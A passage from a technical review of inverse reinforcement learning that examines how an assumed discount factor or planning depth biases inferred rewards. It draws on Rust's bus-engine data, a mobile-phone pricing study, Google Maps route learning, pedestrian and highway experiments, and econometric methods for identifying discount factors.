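The numerator measures how strongly the discount factor tilts the hill, and the denominator measures how sharply the hill bends. On a nearly flat hill, a small tilt moves the top a long way. In the full problem, the values of the states also change with γ, so Lau differentiates the planning equation as well. This gives a set of linear equations whose coefficients all come from the existing fit. The bus problem, with 90 mileage levels and two weights, has 182 equations, which a computer solves almost instantly.

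Lau reports elasticities, the percentage change in a weight for a 1 per cent rise in γ. Under the earlier rule for a single reward k steps away, the elasticity is exactly −k, so a weight with an elasticity of −20 is as sensitive to γ as the weight on a single reward 20 steps away. The next table gives Lau's results for the group 4 buses. For a 10 per cent cut in the operating-cost weight, the last two columns concern the predicted chance that Zurcher replaces an engine in the highest mileage band in a given month and the predicted average gain in the value of his position.

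| γ | Replacement cost | Elasticity of replacement cost | Elasticity of operating-cost weight | Chance of replacement after the cut | Gain in value from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.98 | 0.2 | −4.8 | 9.7% | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 8.15 | 0.5 | −7.0 | 8.9% | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 8.57 | 1.6 | −11.6 | 7.8% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 9.64 | 4.9 | −20.7 | 6.4% | 0.93 |
| 0.9999 | 10.21 | 6.7 | −24.6 | 6.0% | 73.1 |

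The operating-cost weight is much more sensitive to the discount factor γ than the replacement cost is. If the costs continued forever, its elasticity would be −γ/(1 − γ), which is −5.7 at γ = 0.85 and −9,999 at γ = 0.9999. The elasticities from the bus data start close to this formula but level off near −25 as γ rises, because the savings from a new engine end when the old one would have been replaced anyway.

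Rust writes that changing γ from 0.9999 to 0.98 made a negligible difference to the estimated weights. This is hard to reconcile with Lau's elasticities, which imply that the same change should make the operating-cost weight about 50 per cent larger. The likelihood could still be almost the same at both values of γ, since it can be nearly flat over a wide range of weights.

Lau checked the shortcut by refitting the model. The shortcut predicted both weights to within about 1.2 per cent when γ changed by 0.01, but it failed badly for the gain in value at discount factors close to 1. That gain is a sum over the whole future, so it roughly doubles when γ goes from 0.9998 to 0.9999, and a straight-line approximation is inaccurate over that change.

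A rate calculated at one discount factor is only a local guide, and the plausible range can be wide. Lau cites estimates for consumer goods that run from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter. It is therefore useful to know when a weight moves in a single direction over the whole range, because fits at the two ends then give its limits. Lau proves that this happens for rewards of any form if one action resets the state, as a new engine does, and if people are least likely to choose that action just after a reset. With the reward for replacement set to zero, and p(x) as the observed chance of replacement at mileage x, the inferred reward for keeping an engine is

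log[(1 − p(x))/p(x)] + γ·E[log p(x′) − log p(new)].

The observed chances do not depend on γ, so this reward is linear in γ. The formula also gives the mismatch artifact without any planning, as (γ_E − γ_L) times the expected difference in logarithms. Suppose the manager replaces 2 per cent of well-worn engines in a month but only 0.01 per cent of new ones, a difference of log 200, or 5.3. If the manager is far-sighted and the learner assumes a one-month horizon, the learner would add all 5.3 to the monthly cost of running a worn engine. This addition is about half of Rust's far-sighted estimate of the replacement cost.

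Lau estimated the two fitted weights for the buses at about 10,000 discount factors from 0 to 0.9999. As the discount factor rose, the operating-cost weight always fell and the replacement cost always rose. Predictions about changed circumstances need not behave so simply. After the 10 per cent cut in operating costs, the predicted chance of replacement follows differently shaped curves at 230,000, 360,000 and 450,000 miles. A higher discount factor lowers the inferred operating cost, which makes replacement less attractive, but it also makes the planner give more weight to future savings, which makes replacement more attractive. The balance between these effects depends on the mileage. At 360,000 miles they nearly cancel, and the prediction stays between about 4.3 and 4.5 per cent over the whole range of discount factors.

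Fits at two discount factors therefore may not give the limits of a prediction, even if they give the limits of every weight. Lau instead treats γ as another unknown and has an optimiser search for the highest and lowest predictions, using the weights that best fit the data at each γ it tries. For discount factors between 0.7 and 0.95, this search took under a minute and put the chance of replacement in the highest mileage band between 7.8 and 11.0 per cent.

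The method also works on a larger problem. Chen and Choo's 2023 study of how China's one-child policy affected marriage estimates the surplus from different kinds of match, with the discount factor fixed at 0.95. Lau calculated how the differences in surplus between couples depend on that choice. The sensitivity is typically between 20 and 60, so changing the discount factor by 0.01 moves an estimated difference by about 0.2 to 0.6. The sensitivity generally rises with the age of the woman in one of the two couples, so a wrong discount factor would distort some comparisons more than others. Compared with Lau's full refits of the model, the method had a median error of 0.04 per cent at a discount factor of 0.945 and 2.2 per cent at 0.97. A few percentage errors were very large, but only where the surplus difference was close to zero.

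### Mobile-phone customers less patient than the learner

The bus fits compare a very patient learner with one that ignores the future. *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies* (Yao, Mela and colleagues, 2012) shows the effect of assuming too much patience. It uses data on 284 Chinese mobile-phone customers who switched from paying by the minute to a monthly plan. The plan cost 98 yuan and included 450 minutes, which expired at the end of the month if unused. Each extra minute cost 0.40 yuan.

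The switch made it possible to estimate the discount factor. When people pay by the minute, a call today doesn't affect the price of a call next week, so an analyst can infer from their usage how much they value calls and how strongly they react to price without knowing their discount factor. The same is true of the last few days of a month on the new plan. Earlier in the month, a customer has to weigh a call now against the risk of extra charges later. Once the analyst knows the customer's preferences from the per-minute and end-of-month calls, the calls made earlier in the month show how much weight the customer gives to later charges.

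Yao and colleagues estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.90, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.97. They then refitted the model at 0.995, a value typical of earlier research.

| | Estimated γ = 0.90 | Assumed γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Price coefficient | 2.15 | 1.81 |
| Mean absolute percentage error, monthly usage | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Fitting the data with the assumed discount factor understates the price coefficient by 16 per cent. Patient customers who disliked the extra charges would have saved more minutes early in the month than these customers did. A learner that assumes they are patient can fit this behaviour only by inferring that they don't mind the charges very much.

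Here the wrong discount factor, 0.995, also fits visibly worse. Its prediction error is 29 per cent larger, and the test statistic against it is 37.4, compared with 3.7 for Rust's test against γ = 0. The model at 0.995 predicts too little calling in the first four-fifths of the month and too much at the end. The misfit shows because the data include decisions with no future consequences, which stop the learner from freely adjusting its estimate of the customers' preferences to suit its discount factor. When the researchers left those decisions out, they estimated a discount factor of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.52, which is too large for the estimate to give much information about the true value.

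They also tested the method on 100 simulated customers whose true discount factor was 0.9 and whose true price coefficient was 1. A learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.995 inferred a price coefficient of 0.53, with a standard error of 0.18, but recovered the customers' basic demand for calls almost exactly. The simulation directly measures the error caused by assuming the wrong discount factor, although it covers only a learner that is too patient, and the standard error leaves the size of that error uncertain.

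A 16 per cent error in one coefficient changed the recommended price plan. In the model with the estimated discount factor, revenue is highest with an allowance of 400 minutes and a charge of 0.36 yuan, which would raise it by 1.11 per cent. With the discount factor set to 0.995, the best plan is 325 minutes and 0.38 yuan. If the first model is right, this second plan would raise revenue by only 0.27 per cent, losing 76 per cent of the possible gain. The company did not try either plan, so these figures are model predictions.

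Yao and colleagues got similar estimates to 0.90 for customers on a larger plan (0.88) and when they fitted each customer separately (a median of 0.87). But a weekly discount factor of 0.90 corresponds to an annual interest rate of over 22,000 per cent. The researchers point to other studies that have found extreme impatience. Their model assumes that customers always know how many minutes they have used. Customers who lost track would also use too many minutes early in the month, so the estimate could reflect inattention rather than impatience. The poor fit at 0.995 is good evidence against combining that discount factor with this model, but weaker evidence that customers discount the future by a tenth every week.

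## Studies of human travel that varied the planning depth

A computer can plan exactly for a bus manager with 90 mileage levels, whatever the discount factor, but not for a worldwide road network or a street full of moving cars. Travel researchers have therefore fitted people's behaviour with approximate planners of different depths. In the two largest comparisons, the planner also had an estimate of the rewards beyond its cutoff, which limits what those comparisons can show about the mismatch artifact.

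### Google Maps: noisy choices first, then the cheapest path

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* infers what people want from a route when they drive or ride a moped or scooter. Every road segment has a reward of zero or less, which depends on features such as predicted travel time, distance and road surface. The learner does not discount later segments. For each recorded trip, its algorithm works as follows:

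1. Under the current reward, find the cheapest path from every segment to the trip's destination. The total reward along that path is the first estimate of the segment's value.
2. Update these values H times. In each round, a segment's new value is log Σ exp(Q), summed over the available turns, where Q is the reward for a turn plus the old value of the segment it leads to. Each round allows for noisy choices one step further ahead.
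3. Convert the final Q values into choice probabilities with the noisily optimal formula.
4. From each point on the recorded trip, simulate one continuation that begins with the driver's actual turn and another that begins with a predicted turn. Both use noisy choices up to step H and then follow the cheapest path to the destination.
5. Raise the reward of roads that appear more often after the driver's actual turns, and lower the reward of roads that appear more often after the predicted ones.

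Three older methods are special cases of the algorithm. With H = 0, there is no noise, and the algorithm becomes maximum-margin planning. With H = 1, it becomes Bayesian IRL, in which a driver compares the best route after each possible turn. With no limit on H, it becomes maximum-entropy IRL, in which a driver weighs every possible route.

H limits how far ahead the learner allows for noise, but not which rewards it counts. The learner counts every reward on the best path to the destination at full weight, even when H is zero. It also recomputes this path whenever the reward changes, so its tail value never goes out of date. This is practical because shortest-path planning takes little computation.

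A small H can still distort the inferred reward, though in a different way from a short horizon. Suppose a driver can turn left onto a single route or right towards four routes that divide later, and all five have the same total reward. If the driver chooses noisily among whole routes, each is equally likely, so the driver turns right 80 per cent of the time. A learner with H = 1 compares only the best route on each side and predicts 50 per cent. To match the 80 per cent, it has to add log 4 (about 1.4) to the reward of at least one route on the right. But if the driver also compares only the best route on each side, the learner with H = 1 is correct and the maximum-entropy learner, which assumes a noisy choice among all five routes, is wrong.

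### What the accuracy figures measure

The researchers trained the worldwide driving model on two weeks of recorded trips. Training was spread over many machines and used the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor. The model exactly matched 49.6 per cent of drivers' routes, compared with 42.8 per cent for a system that picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. The researchers compared the IRL methods in nine metropolitan areas, and the table gives the share of routes matched exactly when every method used the same form of reward, a neural network plus a separate adjustable number for each road segment.

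| Method | Noisy steps (H) | Driving | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 0 | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian IRL | 1 | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| New algorithm | 2, 10 or 100 | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | No limit | 50.1% | 54.9% |

Allowing for some noise clearly helps, but how far ahead the learner allows for it makes little difference. The new algorithm beat the next-best method by only 0.23 percentage points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). It also had an extra setting to tune, the horizon, which may explain part of that margin. The form of the reward mattered much more. Replacing a weighted sum of features with the richer reward raised the new algorithm's driving accuracy by almost five points.

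In a separate test of the horizon, H = 10 gave the highest accuracy, and training was 70 per cent faster than with maximum-entropy IRL. The average drive in the data covers about 100 road segments, so the learner allowed for noise over only a small part of most trips. The researchers suggest that H = 10 did best because people consider many routes within some distance and approximate beyond that distance. They did not test this explanation against others.

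These accuracy figures are more informative about the reward than most imitation scores, because the researchers tested each learned reward by finding the best path all the way to the destination, whatever H was used in training. If the learner had moved the value of later roads into the reward for earlier ones, this planner would have counted that value twice and chosen worse routes. The good results at H = 1 and H = 10 are therefore evidence against a large distortion of this kind, which would not be expected when the tail value includes every later cost.

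The inferred reward may not describe what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The learner gave that segment a large positive correction, which fixed the recommended route but had nothing to do with how much drivers liked the road. The paper also reports no comparison of the rewards inferred at different values of H.

The result would probably be very different if the planner gave no value to anything beyond the cutoff, as in MacGlashan and Littman's method. With a ten-segment horizon, the destination would be out of range for most of an average drive. Since every road has a negative reward, the planner would choose the ten segments with the smallest total penalty, in any direction. Fixed rewards for each road could not correct this, because drivers on the same road have different destinations, and the value of the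 next segment depends on the destination. A feature for the remaining distance to the destination could help, as distance features did in MacGlashan and Littman's navigation task.

### Features that people notice only when they arrive

People may plan far ahead for some features and not for others. Someone walking across a city usually knows roughly how long each route is, but may not notice that a street has trees until they reach the corner. Oyama (2023), in *Global path preference and local response*, built this difference into a route-choice model. Rewards for features that walkers know in advance count for every later street, whereas rewards for features they notice on arrival count only in choosing the next street. In effect, the learner uses a discount factor of 1 for the first group and 0 for the second.

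Oyama first tested the model on simulated travellers in a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The travellers disliked distance and preferred high-capacity roads. In one data set they planned for capacity, and in the other they reacted to it only on arrival. Oyama then fitted both kinds of learner to each data set.

| How travellers treated capacity | What the learner assumed | True weight on capacity | Inferred weight |
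|---|---|---|---|
| Planned for it | They planned for it | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Planned for it | They noticed it on arrival | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Noticed it on arrival | They noticed it on arrival | 2.0 | 1.97 |
| Noticed it on arrival | They planned for it | 2.0 | 0.78 |

The second row covers a case missing from the earlier simulations, in which the demonstrator is far-sighted, the learner is short-sighted and the reward weight is known. The learner understated the weight by a factor of five, whereas Rust's one-month learner inflated it. This is probably because the capacity of the next road is a poor guide to the capacity of the roads after it. A worn bus engine that costs more this month will also cost more next month, so a short-sighted learner can use this month's cost as a stand-in for later ones. It can't do this with a feature that changes unpredictably from step to step. The error also spread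 to the dislike of distance, which the learner inferred as 1.87 instead of the true 2.5.

The last row shows the opposite mismatch. The learner assumes that travellers know about capacity throughout the network, so when they miss high-capacity roads further away, it underestimates how much they care about capacity. A learner that allowed for both kinds of response identified the right one in each data set, with weights of 0.52 and 1.94 on the responses that were present and close to zero on those that were absent.

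Oyama then fitted models to 410 real walks in central Yokohama, using street photographs to measure how much greenery walkers would see. Assuming that walkers planned for greenery, its weight was 0.072 (standard error 0.057). Assuming that they noticed it only on arrival, the weight was 0.139 (standard error 0.046), while the weights on distance, crossings and pavement width hardly changed. A street where greenery fills the whole view counts as about 22 per cent shorter in the first version and about 44 per cent shorter in the second. The recorded walks are about 50 times as probable under the second version, which has the same number of weights, so the data favour it. But the standard errors are large, and a better-fitting version that also adjusts the amount of noise in planning gives 33 per cent.

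A city planting trees to attract walkers would need to know which version is right. If people plan their routes around greenery, trees can draw them from some distance away. If people notice it only when they reach a corner, the trees must be on streets next to routes they already use.

### One reward and several planning depths

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, allowed planning depth to change from moment to moment. They started from adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the person and not from the policy:

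D(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) / (exp(r(s,a)) + π(a|s)),

where r is the reward to be inferred and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking the action. The discriminator adjusts r to separate human actions from the policy's, and the policy learns to earn more of r, which makes its actions harder to tell from human ones. The standard method also includes a potential-shaping term in the formula, and its policy takes rewards over the whole future into account.

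Kim and colleagues instead trained four policies on one shared reward, without shaping. Each policy adds up rewards over its own number of steps and uses a learned value function to estimate the rewards after that. A small network called a router then learns from the person's recorded actions how much weight to give each policy in each state.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant in two computer tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a series of roads within 30 seconds, and the policies planned 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the policies planned between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. The table gives top-1 accuracy on road layouts and traffic scenarios left out of training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of steps at which the model's most likely action matched the person's.

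| Model | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard full-horizon method | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Four depths, weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Four depths, weights chosen in each state | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

The gains over the standard method are substantial, but they don't show that people planned at these depths. On the highway, participants did nothing in 79.4 per cent of the test steps, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would have beaten every model that inferred a reward. Combining several policies also helps by itself. In one highway training run, the policy with the shortest depth scored 0.651, an equal mixture of all four policies scored 0.688, and the router raised this to 0.720.

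The reward comparison matters more for the mismatch artifact. For each person, Kim and colleagues correlated the two methods' rewards for all five actions in the recorded states.

| Rewards compared | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method against the several-depth method | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Two runs of the several-depth method | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Two runs of the standard method | 0.85 | 0.83 |

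The same method gives somewhat different rewards when training starts from different random numbers, so a correlation of 1 between methods is not realistic. Dividing the first row by the geometric mean of the other two, a standard correction for noise, gives about 0.91 for the pedestrian task and 1.0 for the highway task. The highway data therefore show no detectable difference between the methods. The pedestrian difference is small but consistent. Averaged over runs, the two methods agreed less with each other than runs of the several-depth method did for 46 of the 52 people, and less than runs of the standard method did for all 52.

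The largest difference was when a participant stood beside a road with a car close by. The rewards inferred by both methods favoured stepping forward over waiting, but on a scale from −1 to 1 the preference was 0.20 with the standard method and only 0.05 with the several-depth method. The several-depth method also gave a lower preference in the other four off-road situations. A mismatch artifact would lower the preference in this way, because a learner that gives too little weight to a later collision has to assign a lower reward to the step into the road itself. Other differences between the methods, including the missing shaping term, could have the same effect.

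### Why similar rewards don't show that the artifact is small

The learned value functions may have removed most of the mismatch. Both methods use a discount factor of 0.99, and each shallow policy has an estimate of the rewards after its cutoff. Kim and colleagues show that if this estimate is exact, all the depths give the same expected training signal. The depth then affects only how much the policy relies on rewards collected in simulation rather than on the estimate.

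The discriminator's formula gives another reason to expect agreement. Suppose that the policy and the person visit the same states equally often, and let π_E(a|s) be the person's probability of taking an action. The best possible discriminator then gives each action a probability of π_E/(π_E + π) of having come from the person. Without shaping, the formula for D matches this only if

r(s,a) = log π_E(a|s).

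This is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula gives when v is zero and λ is 1, so a perfectly trained discriminator would return it whatever planning depths the policies used. The networks in this study were far from perfectly trained. Their rewards favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten situations that Kim and colleagues examined, although the participants waited more often in six of them. Still, under the formula, the reward tends towards the same answer at every depth.

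Both methods also received the real outcome at the end of each episode. In the pedestrian task, the training signal included a bonus for reaching the far side, larger for quicker crossings, and penalties for collisions and for running out of time. In the highway task, it included a penalty for crashing. Because the researchers supplied the reward for the goal, the inferred reward had less to account for.

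Kim and colleagues caution that the agreement does not isolate the effect of the cutoff, and they do not treat the inferred reward as the true one. The study is good evidence that a learner can sum rewards over a few steps and infer much the same reward as the standard method, if it has a learned tail value and knows the final outcomes. Repeating the experiment with a value of zero beyond each cutoff and without supplying the final outcomes would be a much harder test.

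### How far ahead people plan

People's foresight is limited, so full-horizon planning isn't a neutral standard. Kim and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which planning models with a cutoff explained people's choices better than full-horizon models, and people stopped considering a sequence of moves once it involved a large loss. In the task described in *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*, older adults planned about 0.3 fewer steps ahead than younger adults. Almost everyone planned further ahead when the task allowed more moves. A single depth fitted to a whole group, or carried over from one task to another, will therefore be wrong for many people.

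The effect of time pressure depends on the task. Kim and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Keramati and colleagues in which people planned less far ahead when they had less time. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that even the best competitors made worse decisions without enough time to think. But in a route-planning experiment, *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, messages that stressed urgency reduced planning time without making the routes longer. A short thinking time therefore doesn't show that distant consequences had no influence.

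In a 2023 study of a board game, van Opheusden and colleagues found that players planned more deeply as they became more expert. The model in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* predicts that planning becomes shallower with experience in a familiar task, because people gain less from thinking ahead as their learned values become more accurate. The finding and the prediction are compatible, because board game players keep meeting new positions, while a commuter faces the same junctions every day.

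For reward inference, the number of steps a person consciously plans matters less than how far away a reward can be and still affect their choice. An experienced commuter may think only one turn ahead but know from habit which turn leads to a quick journey. A full-horizon learner could infer this commuter's reward correctly, even though it wrongly assumes that the commuter plans the whole route.

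A visitor without that experience may consider only nearby consequences, and a full-horizon learner then infers the wrong reward. If the visitor misses a pleasant riverside path three streets away, the learner infers that the visitor doesn't care about the river, much as Oyama's learner understated the appeal of high-capacity roads. Decision times may help show how much people plan. In maze searches, *Approximate planning in spatial search* found that people whose choices came closer to an exact calculation took longer before their first decision and spent less time on later ones.

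The depths that Kim and colleagues' router inferred are weaker evidence. Near a vehicle, the router favoured shallower policies in the pedestrian task and deeper ones in the highway task. How much each person's depth changed on the highway had a correlation of only about 0.2 between runs. In the pedestrian task, people whose inferred depth varied less reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30), but this correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for task score.

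A smaller discount factor does not capture every limit on foresight either. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention on a road with cones and parked cars. The learner was given the true reward and could add other rewards, change the noise level and choose any discount factor. It still could not reproduce the driver's behaviour adequately, because it assumed that the driver planned with a complete and accurate picture of the road.

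## Detecting the mismatch and estimating the horizon with the reward

The economists John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) proved that an analyst cannot estimate both the reward and the discount factor from the same records if the reward can take any form. In that case, every discount factor fits the choices equally well. To distinguish the discount factor from the reward, the analyst needs a change in a delay, a second demonstrator with the same reward, or a limit on the form of the reward.

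### Why choices alone are not enough

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give a short proof that in tasks with a fixed end, any discount factor can be paired with rewards that fit the choices perfectly. The analyst picks a discount factor and starts from the last period. Nothing follows that period, so the choice probabilities determine its rewards directly once the analyst has set the reward of one reference action to zero. These rewards give the value of each state at the start of the last period. One period earlier, the analyst discounts those values, subtracts them from the action values that the choices imply, and treats the remainder as the reward. The analyst repeats this step back to the first period.

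The proof allows the reward to differ between periods. If the analyst can assume that the reward stays the same, they can infer it from choices in the last period and the discount factor from choices in earlier periods. The study of Chinese mobile-phone customers used this idea by treating calls at the end of the month as choices with no future consequences.

The problem is harder if the learner also has to infer how the demonstrator plans. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) repeats a simple proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that any reward can explain any behaviour, because the learner can assume a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

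Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. A demonstrator who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative, and the two descriptions are almost equally simple. Similarly, a one-step planner whose reward is the long-run value of each action behaves exactly like a far-sighted planner with the true reward, and is about as simple, because the calculation of long-run value moves from the planner into the reward.

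### Changing a delay

In the earlier example, a worker accepts any chore with a reward penalty below w·γ_E^k, where w is the weight on a payment that arrives k steps later. Suppose the analyst knows neither w nor γ_E, but finds that the worker's limit is 1.90 when the payment takes 5 steps and 1.64 when it takes 20. Dividing one limit by the other removes w:

1.64/1.90 = γ_E¹⁵, so γ_E ≈ 0.99.

Either limit then gives a weight of w ≈ 2. With the 20-step delay alone, a weight of 2 and a discount factor of 0.99 would have fitted as well as a weight of 13.5 and a discount factor of 0.9.

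The estimate is sensitive to measurement error. If the ratio of the two limits is wrong by up to 5 per cent, the estimated discount factor is between about 0.987 and 0.993, which corresponds to planning horizons of 75 to 148 steps. Comparing delays of 5 and 100 steps would narrow the range of horizons to between 95 and 105 steps.

The calculation also assumes that the worker expects the payment to arrive. A worker who doesn't discount, but sees a 1 per cent chance at every step that the employer will go bankrupt, has the same two limits as the worker who discounts. The two would respond differently to a guaranteed payment.

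People seldom face the same choice at several delays, so Dube, Hitsch and Jindal (2012), in *The Joint Identification of Utility and Discount Functions From Stated Choice Data*, created such choices in two surveys. They showed American consumers a schedule of future prices for Blu-ray players and asked whether and when they would buy one. On later screens, the researchers changed the price in a single period. The consumers had to take the prices as given, so the researchers did not have to guess what prices the consumers expected.

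Suppose a price cut today raises the log-odds of buying today, compared with not buying at all, by 0.5. If the same cut a year from now raises the log-odds of buying then by only 0.35, a year's delay multiplies value by 0.7. Dube and colleagues estimated an average annual discount factor of 0.7, which corresponds to an interest rate of 43 per cent. Consumers differed widely and showed little sign of hyperbolic discounting. However, their answers were hypothetical, and some were hard to explain as sensible plans. The model also assumes that consumers know the passing whims that will affect their future purchases.

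### A variable that changes only the future

Suppose an engine manufacturer announces that its prices will rise next year. This month's costs stay the same, so if a bus manager rushes to replace engines, that shows how much next year matters to the manager. Economists call the assumption that a variable leaves present rewards unchanged an exclusion restriction. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) discusses an example from housing research, in which last year's local amenities don't affect how much a resident enjoys the neighbourhood today but help to predict what it will be like later.

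Their method compares two states in which an action has the same immediate reward but different prospects. Any difference in how often people choose it must then come from the future:

difference in log-odds = γ·D(γ),

where D(γ) is the difference in how much the action improves the expected future, compared with a reference action. For any γ, the analyst can calculate D(γ) from the observed choice and transition probabilities, after fixing the reference action's reward. The discount factor is therefore the only unknown, and the analyst can find it by trying values between 0 and 1.

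The equation can have more than one solution. In an example with three states and two actions, the difference in log-odds is 0.04, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. Both fit because an impatient person who sees a large difference in prospects behaves like a patient person who sees a small one. The difference in prospects, D(γ), is about 0.118 at γ = 0.34 and 0.042 at γ = 0.95. The inferred reward for the action also differs, at about 0.08 with the lower discount factor and 0.28 with the higher one.

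If several discount factors solve the equation, a second exclusion restriction can identify the true one, because it has to solve both equations. One restriction is enough if the reference action ends the task or resets the state, as engine replacement does. D then doesn't depend on γ, so there is only one solution as long as D isn't zero. If no discount factor solves the equation, the exclusion restriction or some other part of the model is wrong.

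The method needs variables that affect the value of a choice later but not now, and these can be hard to find. Dube and colleagues point out that a durable product's price, its quality and the supply of products used with it all affect its value both now and later. The method also requires the analyst to know the distribution of the noise in people's choices. Abbring and Daljord cite a proof by Norets and Tang that, with almost no assumptions about this noise, every discount factor fits the choices.

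Abbring and colleagues extend the method to people with present bias, who discount rewards by δ for every step and also multiply all future rewards by a factor b. A reward at the next step then has weight bδ, and one at the step after that has weight bδ². The people in their model foresee their own bias. With two exclusion restrictions, only a finite number of pairs of b and δ fit the choices, but in simulations the data determined the product bδ much more precisely than either b or δ alone.

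That limitation is serious when rewards are distant. With b = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 57 per cent of its weight. Swapping the two numbers leaves the weight on the next step unchanged but cuts the distant reward's weight to less than 0.1 per cent. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for direct evidence of present bias instead. For example, someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. People may also deliberately restrict their future choices, for instance by locking away savings.

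### Limiting the form of the reward

A reward with only a few unknown weights may be unable to compensate for a wrong discount factor. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters*, use this to estimate the discount factor and the weights together. They first estimate the choice and transition probabilities. Then, for each candidate discount factor, they find the weights whose action values best match those implied by the choices, and record the remaining error. Because the reward is a weighted sum, finding the weights takes only least squares. With perfect data, the error is zero at the true discount factor. The data identify the discount factor if the error is zero only there, but not if the error curve is flat at the bottom.

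The method fails if the reward has so many weights that adjusting them can offset any change in the discount factor. It can also give the wrong answer if the assumed form of the reward is wrong. In the bus records, the evidence for a far-sighted manager depended on the cost curve that Rust assumed.

Some parts of a reward can be inferred without knowing the discount factor. Suppose firms decide each year whether to operate in a market, and their future prospects depend on whether they operate this year but not on whether they did last year. Komarova and colleagues compare firms that were already in the market with firms that were not. Firms in both groups face the same future if they make the same choice, so the value of that future cancels in the comparison. The difference in their log-odds of operating therefore equals the cost of entering minus what a firm recovers on leaving. If 95 per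 cent of existing firms stay and 5 per cent of outsiders enter, this net cost is 5.9 in units of the noise, whatever the discount factor.

Giwa and Lee, whose five-state example appeared earlier, also model the reward as a weighted sum of features. Their algorithm starts with random weights and a random discount factor, then adjusts both to make the recorded paths more probable. It raises the discount factor when the recorded paths contain more late reward than the model predicts.

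They tested it on a 5-by-5 grid where 70 per cent of moves succeed, a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, and a 121-cell grid of coloured objects. On the 5-by-5 grid, the estimated discount factor was usually within 0.02 of the true one when few cells had rewards, and within 0.03 when many did. In one test with many rewards and a true discount factor of 0.8, the estimate improved from 0.79 with 150 recorded paths to 0.80 with 240. They do not report a joint fit for the five-state example.

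This accuracy is surprising because their demonstrators are exactly optimal, and such demonstrators often behave identically over a range of discount factors. In Tessler and Mannor's two-step choice, every agent with a discount factor above 1/3 goes right every time, so no amount of data can distinguish 0.5 from 0.9. A larger grid involves more choices, which may narrow these ranges but doesn't remove them. Giwa and Lee present only a few runs and acknowledge that different combinations of reward and discount factor can make the same paths equally probable.

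### Several demonstrators with the same reward

A second demonstrator can remove some of this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that two noisily optimal demonstrators with the same reward and different, known discount factors can reveal the reward up to a constant. Potential shaping depends on the discount factor, so shaping that leaves one demonstrator's behaviour unchanged will usually alter the other's. Observing one demonstrator in two sufficiently different environments can have the same benefit, because potential shaping also depends on where each action leads.

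*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* considers experts who share a reward but whose discount factors are unknown. The researchers searched every combination of discount factors on a grid with steps of 0.01 for a single reward that could reproduce all the experts' noisy choices. With three experts, such a reward existed only at the true discount factors in all three test environments. With two experts in the simplest environment, a reward existed for every pair of unequal discount factors they tried. About 40 per cent of these rewards lost more than half of the achievable value when the researchers used them in new environments.

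Even with enough experts, a poorly chosen objective can give the wrong discount factors. The researchers first extended linear-programming IRL by maximising the total margin by which the experts' actions beat the alternatives. This method gave the three experts discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, although experts with the same reward and discount factor should not behave differently. Their improved version instead maximises the smallest margin, using only the cases where some reward can make the expert's action strictly better. It searches over combinations of discount factors and solves for the best reward at each one.

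For noisy experts, the researchers match how often each feature appears in the experts' behaviour. They show that a common alternative, maximising a discounted likelihood, can give the wrong answer. That likelihood multiplies each action's log-probability by γ once for every step of delay. Log-probabilities are negative, so a smaller γ can improve the score just by giving later actions less weight. A likelihood that weights every recorded action equally doesn't have this flaw.

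The next table shows results for noisy experts. The last column gives the average share of achievable value lost by planning with the inferred reward in new environments.

| Environment | True discount factors | Estimated discount factors | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes that trade reward against risk | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 21% |
| A small reward nearby or a large one far away | 0 or 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 4% |
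| A path beside a cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0% |

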